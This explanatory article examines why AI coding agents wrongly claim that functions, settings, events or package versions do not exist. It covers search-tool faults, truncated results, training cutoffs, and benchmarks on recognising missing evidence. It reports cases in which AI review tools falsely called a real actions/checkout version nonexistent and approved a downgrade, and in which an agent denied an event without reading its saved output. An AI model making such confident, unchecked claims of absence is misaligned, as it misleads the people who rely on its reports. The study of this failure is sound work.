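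Google's Gemini CLI, an agent that runs in the terminal, had another query fault. Its search tool failed when the pattern looked like one of ripgrep's options, according to a note on kb.iter.ca (2026) that links to the bug entry and a proposed fix. Such options begin with hyphens, so a search for the text `--retry-limit` might have triggered the fault.

Filters can also make a search miss code. Restricting ripgrep to shell scripts with `--type sh` leaves out a script called `my-shell-script`, because the filter goes by file extension and this file has none. The order of filters can matter too. If one filter excludes `.toml` files and a later one includes them, ripgrep searches those files, but with the order reversed it searches nothing.

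Models may also have trouble filling in filters correctly. In the bug report *[BUG/Windows] grep_search returns false 0 results with absolute file paths*, a user says the search worked if the agent put only the folder in the path field and the file's name in a separate filter, but agents gave the full path unless told otherwise.

Another user of Google's coding tool reported a broader problem in *The built-in "magnifying glass" search tool is either literally broken*. Agents running Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and other models kept getting "0 results" for text that was in the file. They often then tried a second command with incorrect syntax, and usually found the text with a third, `findstr`. The user wrote that either the tool was broken or the models were calling it incorrectly, and nobody has established which. The wrong-path problem could explain some of these results, but the post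 does not include the queries needed to check this.

A search pattern can also be correct but too narrow. In *The grep was partial. The claim was not*, Truffle describes commenting on a bug that the only `SELECT COUNT` calls, a kind of database query, were at lines 51 and 395. An hour later, a search with a better pattern found three more. Both original matches were real, but by writing "only", Truffle had mistakenly claimed that there were no others.

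### Matches that never reach the model

A search can find the right line without the model seeing it. Tools limit their output to save space in the context window, so a common word may produce more matches than the tool returns. The small search tool described above returns up to 50 matches by default. In Django, a large web framework, a search for `save` can fill that list with uses of the function and leave out its definition. Claude Code's Glob tool stops at 100 files and marks the result as truncated. It sorts files by modification time, so a relevant file can be left out because of when it was last changed.

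Anthropic gives the default limit for a successful command's output as roughly 30,000 characters. If the output is longer, the model gets a short preview from the start and the path of a file with the rest, which it has to open or search. If a command with long output fails, the model gets only about 10,000 characters, taken from the beginning and end, with no path to the missing middle. A match halfway through that output could be lost.

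Models sometimes treat a shortened list of search results as complete, even when the tool's description gives the limit. Styles and Miller (2026), in *WorkBench Revisited*, tested 24 models on 690 office tasks, such as managing email and booking meetings. Most of the search tools had descriptions stating that they returned at most five results. In one recorded failure, a model got five calendar events, treated them as the full list, and answered without a narrower second search. Styles and Miller found that newer models make such errors less often than the models of 2024, but that the cap "still occasionally trips up frontier LLMs". They give no count for this error, but it cannot have been common for the best model, Claude Fable 5, which completed 97.7% of the tasks.

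In the same study, the cap meant that even a careful agent could not have found the correct answer to some tasks. These tasks asked for the person with the fewest or most assignments, but the task search returned only five entries and no tool listed all the people. Styles and Miller raised the search limit to 200 so that an agent could count everyone's tasks.

Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan found similar problems in scientific databases (*Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, 2026). They checked 198 test cases on 15 tools, most of them for biology, and confirmed 91 failures. The most frequent types were missing data or fields (38) and faults in searching, filtering or ranking (20). The researchers built the tests around faults they already suspected, so these figures do not give a failure rate. Their agent generally told the user about obvious errors, such as refused access, but often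 did not mention that a tool might have cut its results short.

JuroOravec (2026), in *Search tool not finding all instances of a searched term*, asked Cursor's agent for every occurrence of `--env-file` in a project of about 195 files. The agent found about 60% of them, while the editor's ordinary search found them all. The agent later ran ripgrep directly and got the missing files. It suggested that the built-in search tool had extra exclusions, but staff did not confirm a cause. If an agent had used the first list to rename the option, it would have left the rest of the occurrences unchanged.

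### The event that had "never happened"

The essay *“Not found” is not “does not exist”* explains how a bad filter, unread output and a misleading check led an agent to deny that a real event had happened. The agent was searching a chat workspace, not a codebase.

In one query, the agent put a person's display name, including the spaces, in a field that required an ID. The workspace's API accepted the filter without an error and returned an empty result because nothing matched. Another query produced so much output that the system saved it to a file. The agent answered without opening the file, so nobody knows whether it contained the evidence.

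The agent had run a control query to check that the search worked. The control returned the expected results, but it left out the clause with the display name, which was the broken part. A better control would have searched for a known message from the same person with the same filter.

The essay shows how to build such a control with four made-up messages. A search for `alpha` in one channel on January 3 correctly returns nothing, because the only message there on that date contains `beta`. The control searches for `beta` with the same channel and date. If it returns that message, the channel and date filters both work.

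### Code that does not contain the name

In the cases so far, the text was somewhere in the files or messages and a better search could have found it. But a program can also have a setting or function whose name is not written in any of its files. These few lines of Python create a retry limit:

```python
import os

SETTINGS = {"timeout": 30}
for action in ("connect", "retry"):
    name = f"{action}_limit"
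    SETTINGS[name] = int(os.environ.get("APP_" + name.upper(), 3))
```

When the program runs, the loop joins each action to `_limit`, creating two settings, `connect_limit` and `retry_limit`. If no other file spells out `retry_limit`, a search for that exact name returns nothing, even if the tool reads every file in full and ignores case. A positive control with `timeout` would succeed because that name is written out. The agent could find the setting by searching for a fragment such as `_limit` and reading the surrounding lines, or by running the program and printing `SETTINGS`, which shows all three entries.

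A search can also miss a setting's value. The last line of the example reads an environment variable, a value that the operating system passes to the program, and uses 3 if it isn't set. If an administrator has set `APP_RETRY_LIMIT` to 10 on the company's server, the limit there is 10. Neither the variable's name nor the number has to appear in the repository, so an agent that reads all the code still can't tell what the server's limit is.

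A search can also miss generated code. For example, a build tool may read a data schema with a field called `retryLimit` and generate a function called `getRetryLimit`. No file contains the function until the build runs, and afterwards it is often in a `build` folder, which many searches skip.

Code can also define a function under one name and use it under another. In Python, `from .http import send as send_request` makes the function `send` available as `send_request`. An agent that searches for `def send_request` finds nothing, although other code can call `send_request`. A line such as `from .http import *` makes many functions available without naming any of them.

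Settings inherited from a framework may not appear anywhere in a project's own files. If a framework retries every failed request three times by default, a project that contains no retry setting still has a retry limit. Someone who wants to change that limit needs the framework's documentation or installed code, and a search of the project's own files covers neither.

Language servers find some of what text search misses, because they follow the structure of the code and can connect a renamed function to its definition. Schmidt (2026) considers this most important before a change to a function, when the agent needs to know everything that calls it. Text search can silently omit some of those calls, and an agent that then renames the function will break them. But language servers usually analyze code without running it, so they too may miss a name like the one in the loop. The language-server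 tool is also inactive in Claude Code's cloud sessions. Language servers can fail silently too. Release notes reproduced by claudekit list a fix for Claude Code's project-wide symbol search, which looks up functions and other named items and had been returning no results.

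## Denials made from memory, without a search

If an agent doesn't search before denying that something exists, it relies on what its model learned in training, which includes nothing about a package version released last month.

### Why a new release looks like an invented one

A model's training data end at a cutoff date, usually months before the model comes out. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists a cutoff of August 2025 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which came out in March 2026. Its training data therefore lacked half a year of software releases on its first day of use, and the gap grows for as long as people use the model.

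A model's knowledge often thins out well before its stated cutoff. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and scored each answer from 0 to 2. Anthropic gives January 2025 as the cutoff of Claude Sonnet 4, but the model's average score dropped from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023, then to 0.05 in December 2024. Models also misjudge where their knowledge ends. Grok-4 gave its cutoff as November 2023, but its developer, xAI, declares a date one year later, which the test results support.

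A version released after a model's training cutoff and a version that was never published are both absent from its training data. Without a list of releases to check, the model may be unable to tell them apart. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models on made-up concepts, has the same weakness as Churilov's outdated package lists. It counts a concept as nonexistent if it does not appear in a large collection of web text that ends in 2023, so people may have coined some of these concepts since.

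Suppose version 3.0 of a package called `retrykit` came out last week, and a programmer updates a project to require it instead of version 2.9. The agent reviewing the change runs on a model whose training data end a year before the release, when 2.9 was the newest version. The agent comments that version 3.0 does not exist and recommends going back to 2.9.

The agent treated its failure to remember version 3.0 as if it had searched thoroughly and found nothing. It should have started with a probability of perhaps 0.95 that the version exists, since programmers seldom ask for versions that don't. If the model remembered 98% of versions, failing to remember this one would cut the odds from 19 to 0.38 and the probability to about 0.28. But the model can't remember anything released after its training cutoff, so for those versions the probability stays at 0.95.

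The version number should also have made the agent cautious, because a new release usually has a number just above the last one the model can recall. Failure to recall a version is stronger evidence that it doesn't exist when the model can recall later ones. If it can recall 2.4.6 and 2.4.8 but not 2.4.7, the maintainers may well have skipped 2.4.7. In either case, the agent could check with one query to the package registry.

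### Reviewing tools that denied a real version

A very similar error happened in March 2026 with `actions/checkout`, a widely used component that copies a repository's files onto the machine that runs its automated jobs. *update readme/changelog for v6* (sciple, 2025) had added version 6.0.0 to the component's list of changes on November 20, 2025. By February 1, 2026, an automatic update tool was proposing version 6.0.2 to another project (Relax-and-Recover, *#3559 PR merged*, 2026).

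On March 15, *Fix claude-code-review checkout action version* (justin808, 2026) proposed moving a project's checkout action from version 6 back to version 4. The description called version 4 the latest major version and stated that "v6 does not exist". Three AI review tools agreed. Cursor's Bugbot called version 6 "non-existent", Greptile gave the change its top confidence score of 5 out of 5, and Claude approved it as a correct fix. justin808 merged the change the next day.

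The three tools' agreement adds little support for the claim, because each could have taken it from the description. Greptile also noted that the project's other workflow files already used version 4, but that doesn't show whether version 6 exists. None of the three cited a list of releases, though they may have checked one. The branch name contains "codex", so the original claim may also have come from a coding agent.

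*fix(code-reviewer): require tool verification before asserting facts about external systems* (Jamie-BitFlight, 2026) describes the same error in another code-reviewing agent. The agent stated version numbers from its training data without checking them, which led to downgrades of correct versions. The proposed remedy was to instruct the agent to check such claims with a tool first. These two cases don't show how common the error is.

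### How far knowledge of libraries lags

Two studies measure how outdated models' knowledge of software libraries is, though neither counts denials. Wang and colleagues gave ten models 1,000 programming questions from Stack Overflow and asked them to note the version of each library they used. The median version a model chose was released 9 to 31 months before that model's cutoff, with a lag of about 16 months for GPT-5.4. This is probably because older versions appear in far more documentation and project files than recent ones. The models also kept choosing the same few versions. For `requests`, a library with more than 50 releases, 75% of the choices were version 2.31.0.

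Both ends of the range are uncertain. The cutoffs for Kimi-K2.5 (9 months) and Qwen3.5-397B (31 months) come from the models' own answers, which can be a year off, as Grok-4 shows. Three quarters of the questions also date from 2020 to 2022, which may have steered the models towards older versions. And a model that recommends version 2 may still have learned in training that version 3 exists.

Models are not always cautious about unfamiliar software. Six models with training cutoffs between April 2024 and January 2025 named version 2.2.5 of NumPy, a mathematics library, even though that version came out in April 2025. They probably guessed correctly by continuing the pattern of earlier version numbers.

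*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 29 versions of three Python libraries. The models had to fill in a missing function call, name a function from its description, or recall a function's inputs. Accuracy stayed level across versions for unchanged functions, but fell towards the newest versions for functions that the maintainers had added, altered or removed. Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5 to 10 points lower on these functions than on unchanged ones. How close a version's release was to a model's cutoff did not explain the decline, so a later cutoff alone may not remove it.

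Telling the models which version a project used did not improve their accuracy, but giving them a description of the function raised it by 10 to 20 points. The models had no tools in these tests. Cipollone and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that an agent looks something up only when it recognises a gap in its knowledge. If they are right, a model that is sure it knows all of a library's functions has no reason to search before denying that one exists. But the tests did not elicit denials. When models chose the wrong function, they often chose another real one from the same library.

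Even a perfect memory of the documentation would not justify a denial. PyTorch included `torch.Size` from its earliest releases, but the official documentation omitted it until July 2024.

### Models that judge whether references are real

The closest measurement of denials from memory comes from academic references, not code. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) assembled 2,526 references, of which 1,036 were correct entries for real papers, nearly all from machine-learning conferences in 2021 to 2023. Many of the false references were real ones with altered details, such as swapped authors or a changed word or two in the title. Language models invented others, and another 108 came from published papers.

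In the main test, twelve models labelled references one at a time as valid, hallucinated or uncertain, without looking anything up. On a set of 1,119 references, the false-positive rate, meaning the share of correct references wrongly flagged as hallucinated, ranged from 5.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 70.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. But Gemini also flagged fewer of the false references, 47.6% compared with 91.1% for DeepSeek.

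Kim and colleagues then tested models on 300 real papers from 2024 and 2025, mixed with 148 false references. Many of the real papers had come out after the models' cutoffs.

| Model | False references caught (2021–2023 set) | Real papers wrongly flagged, 2021–2023 | Real papers wrongly flagged, 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (May 2026) | 75.2% | 7.2% | 7.3% |
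| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (May 2026) | 78.1% | 12.7% | 12.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 61.4% | 14.6% | 76.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.7% | 22.8% | 41.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 75.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 75.9% |

GPT-5.1, which has a cutoff of September 2024, wrongly flagged 56.2% of the real papers from 2024 and 99.3% of those from 2025. GPT-5.4, which has a cutoff 11 months later, made fewer of these errors, but it still flagged 28.0% of the 2024 papers, which its training data could have included, and 56.8% of the 2025 papers.

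The two Claude models flagged new papers no more often than old ones. They have later cutoffs than most of the others, so they may have seen the new papers in training. To check, the researchers gave three models the titles and years of 150 real papers and asked for the authors. Claude Opus 4.7 could name who wrote 29% of the papers, but it also accepted 84% of the papers it could not recall. GPT-5.1 recalled none and flagged 92% as hallucinated. Opus caught 71.6% of the false references among the newer entries, so it was not accepting everything. Training may still explain part of the result, because recognising a title is easier than naming its authors, but it seems a model can fail to recall something without concluding that it is fake.

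### Reminding a model of its cutoff

Kim and colleagues also tried reminding the model in the prompt that its training data have a cutoff, without giving the date. They told it to answer "uncertain" if the paper might be newer than the cutoff or if it could not recall the paper with confidence.

| Model | New papers wrongly flagged, without the note | With the note | "Uncertain" on new references | "Uncertain" on old references |
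|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 75.9% | 0.0% | 94.4% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 80.9% | 0.0% | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.5% | 47.0% | 19.2% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.6% | 9.7% | 48.9% | 8.7% |

(The rates of wrongly flagged papers leave out references that the model labelled uncertain.)

GPT-5.1 and Qwen stopped making false accusations mainly because they nearly stopped giving verdicts on new references. Only Sonnet became much more uncertain about new references but was still willing to judge old ones. For a coding agent, "I can't tell whether version 3.0 exists" is much better than a false denial, provided the agent then checks. If the agent also says this about versions that have been out for years, the note has mostly created more work.

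### When looking something up makes denials more common

Lookups raised the number of false alarms in this study, even though they seem an obvious fix for outdated memory. When GPT-5.1 could make up to five queries to three databases of papers, the share of false references it caught rose from 83.7% to 96.7%, but its false-positive rate also rose, from 41.1% to 47.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's false-positive rate rose from 12.7% to 43.1% when it had access to a checking program that queries several databases.

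The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one lookup found no match. Each database lacks some real papers, so this rule produces more false flags as the agent checks more databases. Suppose three databases each lack 10% of real papers, independently of one another. An agent that flags a paper when any of them lacks it will wrongly flag about 27% of real papers (1 − 0.9³). If it flags only papers that all three lack, it will wrongly flag 0.1%. Kim and colleagues recommend the second rule and would have a person review papers missing from just one source. Either rule can still wrongly flag new papers, because databases can take weeks or months to add them.

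The researchers got much better results when their own checking program examined every reference first and passed only the unresolved ones to Sonnet. This setup caught 99.0% of the false references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the real ones. The researchers treat these figures as a best case because they developed the program alongside the test.

A software version can also be listed in one source and missing from another. Jamie-BitFlight's proposed instruction told the agent to check a component's version against its latest GitHub release. GitHub's reviewing tool, Copilot, flagged the instruction on the grounds that many such components publish versions only as tags, which are labels on a point in the project's history. A search of the releases would then find nothing, and the agent could deny that a real version exists with more confidence than before.

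It is unclear how far the HALLMARK figures apply to claims that something is missing from code. Models had to flag wrong details as well as nonexistent papers, so a model that wrongly flagged a real paper may have believed the paper existed but appeared at another conference. The rates also depend heavily on the prompt. In a smaller test, changing only the wording moved a model's false-positive rate by 10 to 37 points.

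### Fewer inventions, more denials

Developers have good reasons to make models distrust unfamiliar names. An invented package can break a build, and an attacker can register its name and publish harmful code under it. But if a model cannot tell a new package from an invented one, training can only change how readily it rejects both, so training it to invent fewer names would also make it deny more real ones.

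The Claude results in HALLMARK fit this pattern. HALLMARK ran the same test on the same model names in May and September 2026, and something in the online service had changed in between. Opus 4.7 caught more false references in September (90.6%, up from 75.2%), but it also wrongly flagged more real ones (15.4%, up from 7.2%). Sonnet 4.6 also caught more false references (91.6%, up from 78.1%) and wrongly flagged more real ones (16.1%, up from 12.7%).

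The trade-off between catching false references and wrongly flagging real ones is much weaker across models. In September, Opus caught more false references than GPT-5.1 had in May and wrongly flagged less than half as many real ones. A model that is better at telling the two apart can therefore improve on both. Telling them apart is hardest just after the cutoff, where the model has the least information.

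The nearest evidence from software comes from Sonatype, a company that sells data on package versions. Its *Making AI Software Development Safe at Machine Scale* compares seven models, released between February 2025 and February 2026, on about 37,000 packages. Given each package's current version, the models had to recommend a version to use. The share of recommended versions that did not exist fell from about one in four in earlier models to about 6% in the best newer one. Over the same period, the share of packages for which models advised no change rose from about 17% to about 33%.

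Advice to make no change is not a denial, and it is often right. About 93–95% of the packages that models advised leaving alone had no known vulnerabilities. In some cases, though, the advice came close to a claim of absence. One reason Sonatype lists for it is that a version was so recent that the model could not confirm whether a newer one existed. For most of the serious vulnerabilities that this advice left in place, a better version existed. The newer models differ from the older ones in many ways, so the two trends do not prove that training models not to invent things caused the caution.

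Researchers could test the trade-off directly by training a model to stop inventing names and counting its false denials before and after. The test would need to mix invented names with real ones that are just as unfamiliar to the model, such as packages released after its cutoff, because a model that denied everything would get full marks on invented names alone.

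## How language models reason from missing evidence

An agent that searches can still misread the result. Suppose it lists a project's six folders and searches for `retry_limit`, and the tool reports that it searched five folders and found nothing. The model has to notice that the tool skipped `config`, and judge that finding nothing in the other five folders doesn't justify saying the setting does not exist. Researchers have tested these abilities separately, mostly on text other than code, and a model may be good at one and poor at the other.

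### Noticing that something is missing

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of the lines deleted, and asked them to list the deleted lines. The 4,302 tasks used poems, number sequences and GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code.

The researchers scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of deleted lines that the model named with the share of named lines that were missing. A model that copied out the whole original would catch every deletion but score only about 18%. Naming a line that is still there amounts to a small false claim of absence, but the published scores don't show how often models did this or how often they overlooked a deletion.

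| Model | Poems | Number sequences | Code changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.5 | 91.4 | 35.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.8 | 58.7 | 29.0 |

No model scored above 40.0% on code changes, although these texts were on average about a third as long as the poems. Models also tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing, at least in poems and number sequences. This suggests that a coding agent might not notice that its search has skipped one folder out of fifty.

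A coding agent can use a simple program to compare two texts and find every deleted line, but only if it has the full list to compare against. Without a full list of the places where a setting could be defined, the agent can't use such a program to find out that it forgot to consider environment variables.

### Why gaps are hard to see

The same models were much better at finding additions. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from *Harry Potter* instead of deleting lines, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code changes, so the length and format of the texts can't explain most of the difficulty of finding deletions.

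Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism a language model uses to draw on earlier parts of its text. Attention scores how relevant the words at each position are to the model's current step. A deleted line occupies no position, so the model can't attend to it as it can to an inserted line.

To test this idea, the researchers put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. On code changes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score without reasoning rose from 35.7% to 64.9%, GPT-4.1-mini's from 31.3% to 46.8% and Llama 4 Maverick's from 29.0% to 46.8%.

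These gains fit the explanation but are weak evidence for it. The marker shows the model where each gap is and how many there are, which would help whatever caused the difficulty. The marker's wording also mattered. A row of ten underscores gives the model a position to attend to as well, but it raised GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 4 Maverick to only 36.5% on code changes.

The number sequences are harder to reconcile with a strong version of the explanation. A deleted number leaves no position to attend to either, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 91.4% on the sequences without markers or reasoning. The numbers are a fixed step apart, so the model can probably work out which numbers should appear and check for each. *SetLexSem Challenge* (2024) also reports 80–90% accuracy for a model asked which items are in one set but not in another, so models built on attention can evidently find some absences.

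Another possible cause is a limit on how much information a model can carry from one part of its text to another. Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) analyse this limit mathematically in *Lost in Transmission*. In their analysis, a model can easily find one known item in a long text because it needs only a single lookup. Naming an item that is in one list but missing from a second is hard because the model may have to keep track of every item it has seen in both, and the amount of information it must then carry grows with the number of possible items.

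Schnabel and colleagues prove that written reasoning avoids the limit by breaking the problem into small lookups. In their experiments, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did very well on hard problems of this kind when they could reason at length, sometimes for more than 10,000 tokens. But in AbsenceBench, reasoning raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on code changes only from 26.2% to 30.9%. Neither account explains why the task is so much harder with code than with poetry.

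These scores are also old. In June 2026, the official leaderboard for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still listed only the original 14 models, so it doesn't show how far newer models have improved.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as checkers of clinical notes. Each model compared a note with the transcript of the consultation, and the test was whether it rated a flawed note below a correct version of the same note. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, eight checker designs scored 0.79–0.94 when the flaw was an added or altered fact, but only 0.50–0.63 when a fact was missing. Doctors in a separate study caught omissions about as often as other errors.

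The checkers improved when the model listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. Rewording the prompt or taking a vote among several answers did not make them usable. A single prompt that listed and checked the facts caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 6.2% of correct notes. That detection rate is still low, but the method would carry over to code. An agent checking whether it searched the `config` folder has something specific to look for in its trace, unlike one checking whether it missed anything.

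### Judging whether the evidence supports "no"

A model that notices a gap in the evidence must also understand what follows from it. Min and colleagues built a test of this judgment called CROWN-QA. Its main part has 2,500 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair have the same question and the same list of facts, none of which answers the question with "yes". They differ only in what the list is said to cover.

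In one pair of tasks, the question is whether a conference published a paper with "structured prompt plans" in its title. Both tasks list the same three titles, none of which contains the phrase. The right answer is "no" if the titles come from the "master index" of the proceedings, but "unknown" if they come from a "highlights digest".

In a pair about code, the question could be whether a project has a function called `resetRetries`. The model gets a list of 20 function names that doesn't include it. In one version, the list is the project's complete symbol index, which lists every named item in its code, so the answer is "no". In the other, the list is the first 20 hits of a search for functions, so the answer is "unknown". The answer is also "unknown" when the list is complete but too narrow, such as a full index of the `network` folder alone. Half of the pairs use a narrow list.

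Over-closure is answering "no" when the evidence is incomplete and the right answer is "unknown". Under-closure is answering "unknown" when the evidence is complete and supports "no". The test counts both errors, so a model can't do well by always being cautious or always confident.

When the prompt did not explain the rule, all three models over-closed more often than they under-closed. Qwen3.5-9B over-closed on 37.2% of the tasks with incomplete evidence, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 40.8% and Gemma-4-12B on 76.0%. They got both halves right in 42.8%, 47.6% and 23.2% of pairs, respectively. Gemma's under-closure rate was only 0.9%, mainly because it answered "no" to almost everything.

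An over-closed answer is unjustified but may still be true. Suppose a setting has a 23% chance of existing after one search fails to find it, as in the earlier calculation. A model that answers "no" 40.8% of the time, whether or not the setting exists, would falsely claim that the setting doesn't exist in about 9% of all such cases (0.408 × 0.23).

### When the source only implies that it is partial

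Min and colleagues expressed coverage in four ways. For each, the table gives a code version, which was added for comparison and was not in the test, and the share of pairs that Claude Haiku 4.5 got completely right. Each pair has one complete list and one partial list. The pairs don't include lists that were complete but too narrow.

| How the coverage is expressed | A partial source in code search | Plain prompt | With the rule | With the rule and reasoning |
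|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated outright | "This is not the complete list of functions" | 38.0% | 97.8% | 100.0% |
| Paraphrased | "A selection of the project's functions" | 30.4% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Implied by the type of source | "The release highlights list these functions" | 9.3% | 10.6% | 15.1% |
| Obscured by mention of a complete source | "The project has a full symbol index. A search returned these functions" | 26.6% | 57.1% | 75.6% |

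Given the rule, Haiku made almost no mistakes when the text plainly described what the list covered. It failed when it had to infer from the type of source that the list was partial. Across the three models and four main prompts, the models were right in 82.4–100% of cases where the source implied a complete list, but in only 0–27.9% where it implied a partial one. With three of those prompts, Gemma got none of the implied partial cases right.

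This is probably the situation most like a coding agent's, because documentation pages and change summaries are seldom marked as incomplete. An agent makes this mistake when it reads a library's release notes, finds no mention of a retry option and concludes that the library doesn't have one.

The correct answers in these cases depend on how one reads phrases such as "briefing summary" or "activity feed". Min and colleagues set those answers by design and checked a sample by hand, but did not measure how people answer the same questions. Still, most readers would expect a "highlights digest" to leave things out, and the models did badly with all four types of partial source.

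### What prompting changes

Min and colleagues tried seven prompts. The "rule" is to answer "no" only when the evidence is complete for the exact scope of the question. The "cautious" prompt adds an instruction to answer "unknown" when in doubt, and with the "self-check" prompt, the model reviews its first answer. The certificate is a short form in which the model describes the scope of the question and what the evidence covers, then states whether the evidence is complete for the question.

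Each cell gives over-closure first and under-closure second:

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 37.2% / 21.6% | 40.8% / 11.8% | 76.0% / 0.9% |
| Rule | 26.9% / 13.2% | 13.3% / 19.6% | 44.6% / 5.4% |
| Rule and reasoning | 27.9% / 4.4% | 12.4% / 7.8% | 24.8% / 4.9% |
| Rule, cautious | 13.0% / 30.6% | 12.1% / 21.7% | 31.0% / 6.8% |
| Rule and self-check | 8.8% / 42.3% | 16.6% / 13.1% | 51.8% / 2.0% |
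| Certificate | 20.4% / 14.0% | 13.3% / 11.0% | 55.6% / 1.9% |
| Certificate and reasoning | 24.6% / 4.0% | 17.6% / 6.6% | 40.3% / 1.6% |

Some of these changes were improvements overall. The rule with step-by-step reasoning raised Haiku's accuracy, averaged over the two correct answers, from 73.7% to 89.9%, and Gemma's from 61.5% to 85.2%. Others mostly reduced one error but increased the other. The self-check cut Qwen's over-closure from 26.9% to 8.8% but raised its under-closure from 13.2% to 42.3%. A coding agent that behaved this way would make fewer false denials but would often fail to say "no" after reading a complete list.

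The averages also combine cases where reasoning helped with cases where it hurt. Adding reasoning to the rule made Haiku 11.8 percentage points more accurate on complete evidence but 5.8 points less accurate on implied partial evidence. Qwen's accuracy changed in the same directions. Gains on complete lists matter less than the averages suggest for an agent that rarely has complete evidence.

The cautious prompt raised Haiku's accuracy on implied partial evidence to 39.7%, and the self-check raised Qwen's to 57.7%, the highest for any model and prompt. Gemma stayed at 0% with both prompts. But with the self-check, Qwen was right on only 53.8% of the matching complete lists, so it had become much more likely to answer "unknown" whatever the source.

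To find where the judgment goes wrong, Min and colleagues compared each field of the certificates with the correct answer and recorded the first one that was wrong. Errors most often began in the description of the evidence's coverage, which accounted for 50.1% of Qwen's errors, 45.4% of Haiku's and 72.0% of Gemma's, or about 60% of all errors. Only 1.3% of Gemma's errors began in the final judgment. Usually Gemma had described a partial list as complete and answered "no" on that basis.

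A coding agent could make the same error by writing "searched the whole project" after a search that skipped ignored files. Its conclusion would follow logically from a false description of the search. A model's account of what it searched is therefore poor evidence unless someone checks it against the trace. The certificates also record only what the models wrote, which may differ from how they reached the answer.

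When the evidence was partial but mentioned a complete source, asking for reasoning before the certificate lowered Haiku's accuracy by 37.2 percentage points and Qwen's by 29.8, but raised Gemma's by 19.9.

### Real documents

The second part of CROWN-QA uses conference proceedings and drug labels. For each question, one version of the evidence covers everything the question asks about, another is complete for a narrower scope, and a third is a partial selection.

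On the proceedings, Qwen given the same rule answered "unknown" to every question, including those with complete evidence, while Gemma answered "no" to nearly every question. The rule made Haiku worse at recognising partial evidence. Its accuracy on the partial lists fell from 20.3% with the plain prompt to 3.0% with the rule. The best prompt, a certificate with reasoning, raised Haiku's accuracy to 47.4%.

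Drug labels were easier. With the rule and reasoning, every model was right on at least 94% of the complete sections, all of the narrower ones, and at least 85% of the partial ones. The partial text on these labels states that it does not include all the information needed to use the drug, so the models did not have to infer that it was incomplete.

CROWN-QA tested small models and no frontier models. Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B have about 9 and 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Haiku is the smallest of Anthropic's usual model sizes. The strongest models may do much better. The models also had no tools, so they could not search again, as a good agent should when the evidence is partial. The test shows that the error is easy to produce in small models, but it does not measure how often coding agents make it.

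### Whether grading encourages confident denials

Confident denials may also come from the way developers train and grade models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. The student should always guess, because a guess may earn a point and never loses one. Models optimised for such tests learn to guess too.

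The incentive is easy to calculate for an absence claim. After an empty search that leaves a 23% chance that the setting exists, "no such setting" is right 77% of the time. It therefore earns an average of 0.77 points, while "I don't know" earns nothing. A test can remove this incentive by deducting points for wrong answers. If the deduction is *t*/(1 − *t*) points, guessing pays only when the model's chance of being right is above *t*:

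| Points lost for a wrong answer | Confidence needed (*t*) | Average score for "no such setting" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.77 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.08 |
| 9 | 90% | −1.30 |

Coding tests often have no such deduction. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists SWE-bench, in which models fix real bugs in software projects, among the tests that grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for expressing uncertainty. An agent that stops to say it can't tell whether a function exists therefore scores nothing, while one that assumes the function doesn't exist and writes a working duplicate may pass.

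Some evidence from training supports this account. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for saying "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. Rewards can therefore change how readily a model guesses, but this doesn't show that existing tests caused the guessing or that the same reward would reduce false denials about code.

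The account is still a hypothesis about why coding agents falsely deny that things exist. Vempala, a co-author of the work, calls it "entirely theoretical" in the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Why language models hallucinate*, says evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but encourage guessing.

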